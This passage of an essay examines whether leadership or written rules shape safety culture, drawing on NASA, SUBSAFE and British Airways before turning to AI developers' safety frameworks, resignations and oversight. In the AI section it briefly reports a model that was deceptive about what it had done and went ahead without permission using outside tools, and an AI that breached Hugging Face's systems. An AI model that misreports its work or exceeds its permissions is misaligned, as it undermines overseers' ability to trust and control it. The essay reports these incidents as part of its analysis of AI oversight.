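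Her account counts against relying on written rules, since NASA had many and people largely obeyed them. It also doesn't fit particularly well with the claim that leaders set the culture. Much of the dangerous habit developed among engineers and middle managers as they worked on a specific technical problem. Senior leaders contributed mainly by accepting budgets and schedules that made it hard to stop flying.

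Leveson uses feedback loops to model a similar process before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Outside pressure led NASA to launch more often. When it met its targets, people expected more, which increased the pressure. The safety program should have counteracted this pressure, but finding problems delayed launches, which gave managers a reason to make safety work a lower priority. Cuts to the safety program rarely caused an accident immediately, so every successful flight seemed to confirm that the cuts had been harmless. Even fixing problems could make managers complacent, because they took the number of repairs as proof that the shuttle had become much safer.

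NASA managers were under schedule pressure because the agency had committed to completing the core of the International Space Station by February 2004, which it could do only if no launch was late. They received a screen saver that counted down the seconds to the deadline. In 1995, an official review had recommended cutting back safety work and dismissed critics as part of a "safety shield conspiracy".

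NASA's written safety rules had also weakened. The agency once applied common safety standards to all its programs but later let program managers set their own. Under the shuttle program's revised standard, engineers had to revisit a hazard analysis only after a design change, not after an unexpected event in flight. Foam could therefore keep breaking off the fuel tank without triggering a new analysis, and a piece of it eventually caused the loss of Columbia.

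The model suggests why leadership commitment may not last, although it was built after the accident and can't prove that these loops caused it. Managers can sincerely care about safety and still cut it back a little each year, because the evidence they see makes each cut look safe. If the model is right, replacing the managers would achieve little when the new ones face the same pressures and see the same evidence.

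On Deepwater Horizon, the safety evidence itself was unreliable. Workers felt able to raise safety concerns with managers on the rig, but feared reprisals if they took them to divisional or corporate level. In a confidential survey before the explosion, one worker reported being "petrified" of dropping anything from a height. The area below was closed off, so nobody would have been hurt, but the worker expected to be fired. As Leveson recounts, many workers entered fake data into Transocean's formal system for tracking safety issues, which gave the company a distorted picture of safety on the rig. This case supports the strong form of the claim, because fear of management turned a written procedure into a source of false reassurance.

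### SUBSAFE and British Airways

The best counterexample is SUBSAFE, a program the US Navy created in response to the sinking of the nuclear submarine Thresher in 1963 with 129 people aboard. SUBSAFE sets written requirements for the parts of a submarine that keep water out and allow it to surface after flooding. However confident its engineers are, the Navy certifies a submarine only if documented evidence, such as test results and inspection records, shows that the work meets those requirements.

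SUBSAFE also divides power among three authorities. A program manager is responsible for cost and schedule, a separate technical authority decides which designs are acceptable, and a third group checks that everyone has complied. Even when a program is late or over budget, its manager can choose only from designs that the technical authority has approved.

Between 1915 and 1963, the U.S. Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. It has never lost one that met the requirements of SUBSAFE, its submarine safety program. The Scorpion, which sank in 1968, had not been fully certified. Better technology and training probably explain part of the improvement, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects from SUBSAFE's. Still, the program has operated for more than six decades under many admirals, which is difficult to explain if written policy matters little without the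 right leader.

The shuttle program differed mainly in who could change the rules. NASA's program managers controlled the standards that were supposed to restrain them, and the standards weakened under pressure. Leveson notes that after the Columbia accident, NASA moved responsibility for safety standards outside its individual projects.

SUBSAFE needs leaders who will pay for it and accept delays. It also has some of the advantages of high-reliability organizations (HROs), such as well-understood technology and no commercial rivals, and its scope is narrow. In addition, a disaster had persuaded its founders that the program was needed.

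British Airways told its flight crews in a written order that it would not normally discipline anyone for reporting a safety incident. It made an exception for conduct that no reasonably prudent employee with the same training would have engaged in. The order gave employees a standard they could cite if a manager wanted to punish them.

The airline backed the promise with practical arrangements. As *Engineering a Safety Culture* describes, pilots had to file incident reports under their names, but from 1992 they could also fill in a confidential questionnaire about human errors and their causes. The safety department promised to destroy each questionnaire after processing the data, and the program received 550 usable responses in its first year. The airline also scanned flight recorders for unsafe events, which could reveal problems that nobody had chosen to report. If an event was serious,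 a pilots' union representative had to discuss it with the crew without revealing their names to management.

Reports increased and the number graded as high-risk fell, but the airline did its own grading, and serious accidents were too rare to show whether passengers were safer. The scheme also depended on management more than SUBSAFE did, because the order let the company judge what counted as reckless and a later management could have rewritten the order. The union was already involved in handling the data, so it would have been harder to do this quietly.

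## Evidence from AI developers

AI developers have no injury rates to compare, and the catastrophes that people fear most from AI have not happened. Outsiders can still read the companies' policies, hear from their employees and examine the few decisions in which a company gave something up to put safety first.

### Audits of written policies

Many developers publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and what the company will do about them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of these against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0 percent on any criterion it didn't mention, and firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere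 to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A framework that combined the best existing provision for each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

The criterion closest to leadership commitment is "tone from the top". Anthropic, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 each scored 50 percent, while Meta and Google DeepMind scored 10 percent. xAI's score was based on its warnings about the dangers of AI and its statement that it "seriously considers safety and security". But xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that normally reports a model's test results, although it had committed in its framework to sharing such results. When it revised the framework in August 2025, it also changed "would" to "may" in several places. xAI's score suggests that a company can match Anthropic on this criterion without its leaders giving anything up.

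Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or lower on risk culture, meaning habits of noticing and discussing risk in daily work. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75 percent, for commitments such as regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early warning signs. Stelling and colleagues graded only the frameworks, and they acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it writes down, so the low scores don't show that the eight companies have poor cultures. Under the strong form of the claim, written policy is a poor guide to what a company does, so grading policies can't test the claim.

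Ratings also depend heavily on what the raters count. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. AI Lab Watch, which also considers companies' other safety practices, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. Stelling and colleagues' own organization, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall in their ratings.

The audit is more informative about who holds formal power than about attitudes, because a company's documents can assign that power. In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues called for chief risk officers and internal audit teams. Only Anthropic's framework describes a comparable officer in detail. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves training and deployment decisions, and staff can anonymously report breaches of the framework to that officer. Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero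 on internal audit.

Frameworks are also gaining some legal force. A California law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, regardless of what its leaders think of the document. But it remains unclear what counts as a violation, and a company can lower its legal risk by promising less in its framework.

### What employees have said

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned from the company in May 2024. The team worked on controlling future superhuman AI systems. According to Fortune (2024), Leike said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities. OpenAI had publicly pledged 20 percent of its computing power to the team. But according to Lawfare, Leike said the team had been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI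 dissolved it almost immediately after he and its other leader, Ilya Sutskever, left.

Computing power was OpenAI's main expense, so keeping the pledge would have been a costly sign of commitment. But outsiders couldn't see how much computing power the team received and had to rely largely on Leike's account. A later Fortune article (2024) argued that the tone set by chief executive Sam Altman must have contributed to the departures of safety staff, but acknowledged that his direct involvement was unclear.

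David Robinson's resignation in October 2026 is more relevant to the question of rules and culture, because he had written some of the rules. He led the drafting of OpenAI's current framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese news report. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that he called the company's culture "broken" in an essay for The Atlantic. He mainly criticized what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", which means looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. Robinson argued that this approach guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. In one of his examples, OpenAI's own AI breached systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

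*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Robinson as saying that his colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", but that the company "sprints from one launch to the next". Vaughan described how conscientious people at NASA similarly came to accept more risk under a demanding schedule. Robinson's essay still implicates OpenAI's executives, because they have the most control over the launch schedule.

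Robinson's remedy fits the strong form less well, because much of it is engineering and written procedure. He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow, careful planning so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. His essay gives reason to doubt that one more rule would fix OpenAI, but it also suggests that a different set of rules, properly followed, would help.

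OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage.

Some readers questioned Robinson's motives. 凤凰网 quotes commenters who wanted anyone leaving an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how much stock they held and how much they had sold. Such disclosure would be useful, but it would do little to settle the question of motives. A former employee who still owns stock loses money if the criticism hurts the company, and one who has sold it has less to lose by speaking honestly.

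Staff at Anthropic have made similar complaints. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly criticized the company's safety practices, and several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. The November 2026 Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released. Researchers and employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

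OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and cited delays to the early training of a recent model to allow for more security.

Two dozen people can't represent companies with thousands of employees. Reporters hear mostly from staff who are worried enough to talk, and on some points Mills's sources included people outside both companies. People who resign over safety are also likely to be among the most dissatisfied. Their testimony is better evidence that a particular problem exists than evidence of how many colleagues see it. Safety climate surveys in other industries reduce this bias by asking the whole workforce the same questions in confidence. An AI developer could commission such a survey and publish the results.

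Leike and Robinson nonetheless made similar complaints, more than two years apart, about the same company under the same chief executive. We would expect this if Altman sets the culture, but the intense competition throughout the period could have produced the same complaints under a different chief executive.

### Pressure from below

Researchers can sometimes change what executives do. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), another Axios report, describes how OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped plans to give a further $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had criticized. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an independent auditing bill in California. Employees say they helped move the company away from resisting regulation.

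Elite researchers are influential partly because companies need them and there are few of them. Companies have offered some of them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep such people. A threat to resign carries more weight from these researchers than it did from the chief risk officer in Hendrycks's story, whom the company easily replaced.

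If the employees' account is right, it counts against a purely top-down view of safety culture. OpenAI, however, told Curi that internal debate is healthy but that its policy positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology and how quickly that technology is advancing. People close to the companies also said that executives were reacting to safety incidents and a political backlash. Some regulation looked inevitable, so it made sense to try to shape it. These causes probably worked together. Curi's examples concern lobbying and donations, where giving way is a smaller sacrifice for a company than delaying a model would be.

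Leaders also decide how much dissent to allow. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, reportedly safety researchers, for what it called mishandling sensitive information outside its established procedures. Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as the company's chief futurist in July, accepted that safety researchers shouldn't be free to disclose any technical secret. But he argued that OpenAI needed to say what kind of information could justify such a damaging step.

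Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were fair. Either way, the dismissals may discourage other employees from raising concerns, particularly as Stelling and colleagues found no commitment against retaliation in OpenAI's framework. In its own framework, Anthropic promises to protect people who report violations and not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

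### Two decisions about safety

In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model was better than its predecessors at completing hard tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was also more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

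Researchers raised concerns, and OpenAI's leaders gave up a launch that was days or weeks away. This is close to Leveson's test of whether management backs employees who choose safety over production. OpenAI's framework probably didn't force the decision, since it makes the company's leaders "responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks", and lets them decide without the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews test results.

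However, OpenAI may not have given up much by cancelling the launch. According to Zeff, it planned to focus instead on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable, so it was still pursuing development. A company that cared only about revenue could have made the same choice, because customers might not have wanted an assistant that misreported its work and exceeded its instructions. Another incident would also have been especially damaging after a summer of reports about AI systems going rogue. The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) notes that Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had both called for slower AI development that month, so pressure from rivals may also have eased a little.

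Canceling a release also doesn't remove the danger. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including the Hugging Face breach. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Jain herself said development had to be safe inside the company as well as after release. The public knows much less about how OpenAI used the model internally than about the canceled launch.

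Anthropic changed its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in the opposite direction. In the May 2025 version, it publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. But it said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if competitors lacked equivalent ones, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. In February 2026, Anthropic released a third version without the commitment to pause unilaterally.

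Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with publishing extensive reasons for the change. They contrast this with xAI and Google DeepMind, which had weakened parts of their frameworks without a clear justification. Publishing the reasons makes it easier for others to judge the decision, but it doesn't restore the commitment. Anthropic's leaders could remove the rule with the board's approval, much as NASA's program managers could loosen their own standards, which the managers of the Navy's submarine program can't do.

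Competition probably explains this decision better than it explains OpenAI's. A developer loses most by pausing when its rivals don't, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has warned that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage. Google DeepMind and Meta also judge some risks in their frameworks relative to what other companies' models can do, so a company that lowers its standards gives the others grounds to lower theirs.

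Leaders who care about safety might drop a promise if keeping it would mostly benefit less careful rivals, but leaders who simply don't want to stop might drop it too. Amodei's later call for the whole industry to slow down, which Altman backed, is consistent with concern for safety, but it is weak evidence because a company gives up much less by asking everyone to slow down than by slowing down alone.

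In both decisions, what leaders wanted mattered more than the written policy. OpenAI's leaders held back a model that their framework apparently allowed them to release, and Anthropic's leaders removed a commitment that might have forced them to stop. This supports the strong form for policies that leaders control, but neither case tests a rule that they can't waive or rewrite.

### Who can overrule the leaders

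OpenAI's board has the formal power to reverse management's decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand information. In November 2023, the board fired chief executive Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of the company's employees then threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. The directors had the authority to remove him but not enough support to make the decision last. Staff pressure protected the chief executive from the board in this case, though it later pushed OpenAI toward supporting regulation.

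Anthropic has a body outside its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under the May 2025 framework, the company consulted the trust on policy changes, sent it reports on dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and shared deployment decisions with it before going ahead. Stelling and colleagues found no clear equivalent at the other eleven companies.

That framework gave the trust a right to be informed and consulted, but left the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic has since gone public, so its leaders may also face pressure from shareholders to put profit first. Even an oversight body with formal power to intervene might fail if most of the staff sided with the chief executive, as happened to OpenAI's directors.

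### What an outsider can check

Anyone can compare successive versions of a company's safety framework and see whether "will" has become "may". They can also check whether the company publishes the test results it promised with each new model, and whether it supports or opposes safety bills. Canceled launches are informative when the company explains what went wrong, especially if the delay was long or a rival gained from it. Public criticism from current employees is a good sign in one respect, because it suggests they don't expect to lose their jobs over it.

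A job candidate can find out more by checking the contract for non-disparagement terms before signing and asking what would happen to their stock if they criticized the company after leaving. Candidates can also ask interviewers to describe a recent case in which a safety concern delayed a launch, including who raised the concern and what that person does now. Someone joining a safety team can ask how much computing power the team was promised and how much it received. Interviewers may decline to answer simply because the information is confidential, so it helps to ask former employees the same questions.

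Much of the best evidence stays inside the companies. Outsiders rarely learn which warnings executives rejected, what executives told the board, or how safety teams' budgets changed as a deadline approached. They also know little about how developers use their most capable models before release. According to Mills, some employees want companies to stop releasing such models altogether. Outsiders would then have no launch to examine, and possibly no public test results.
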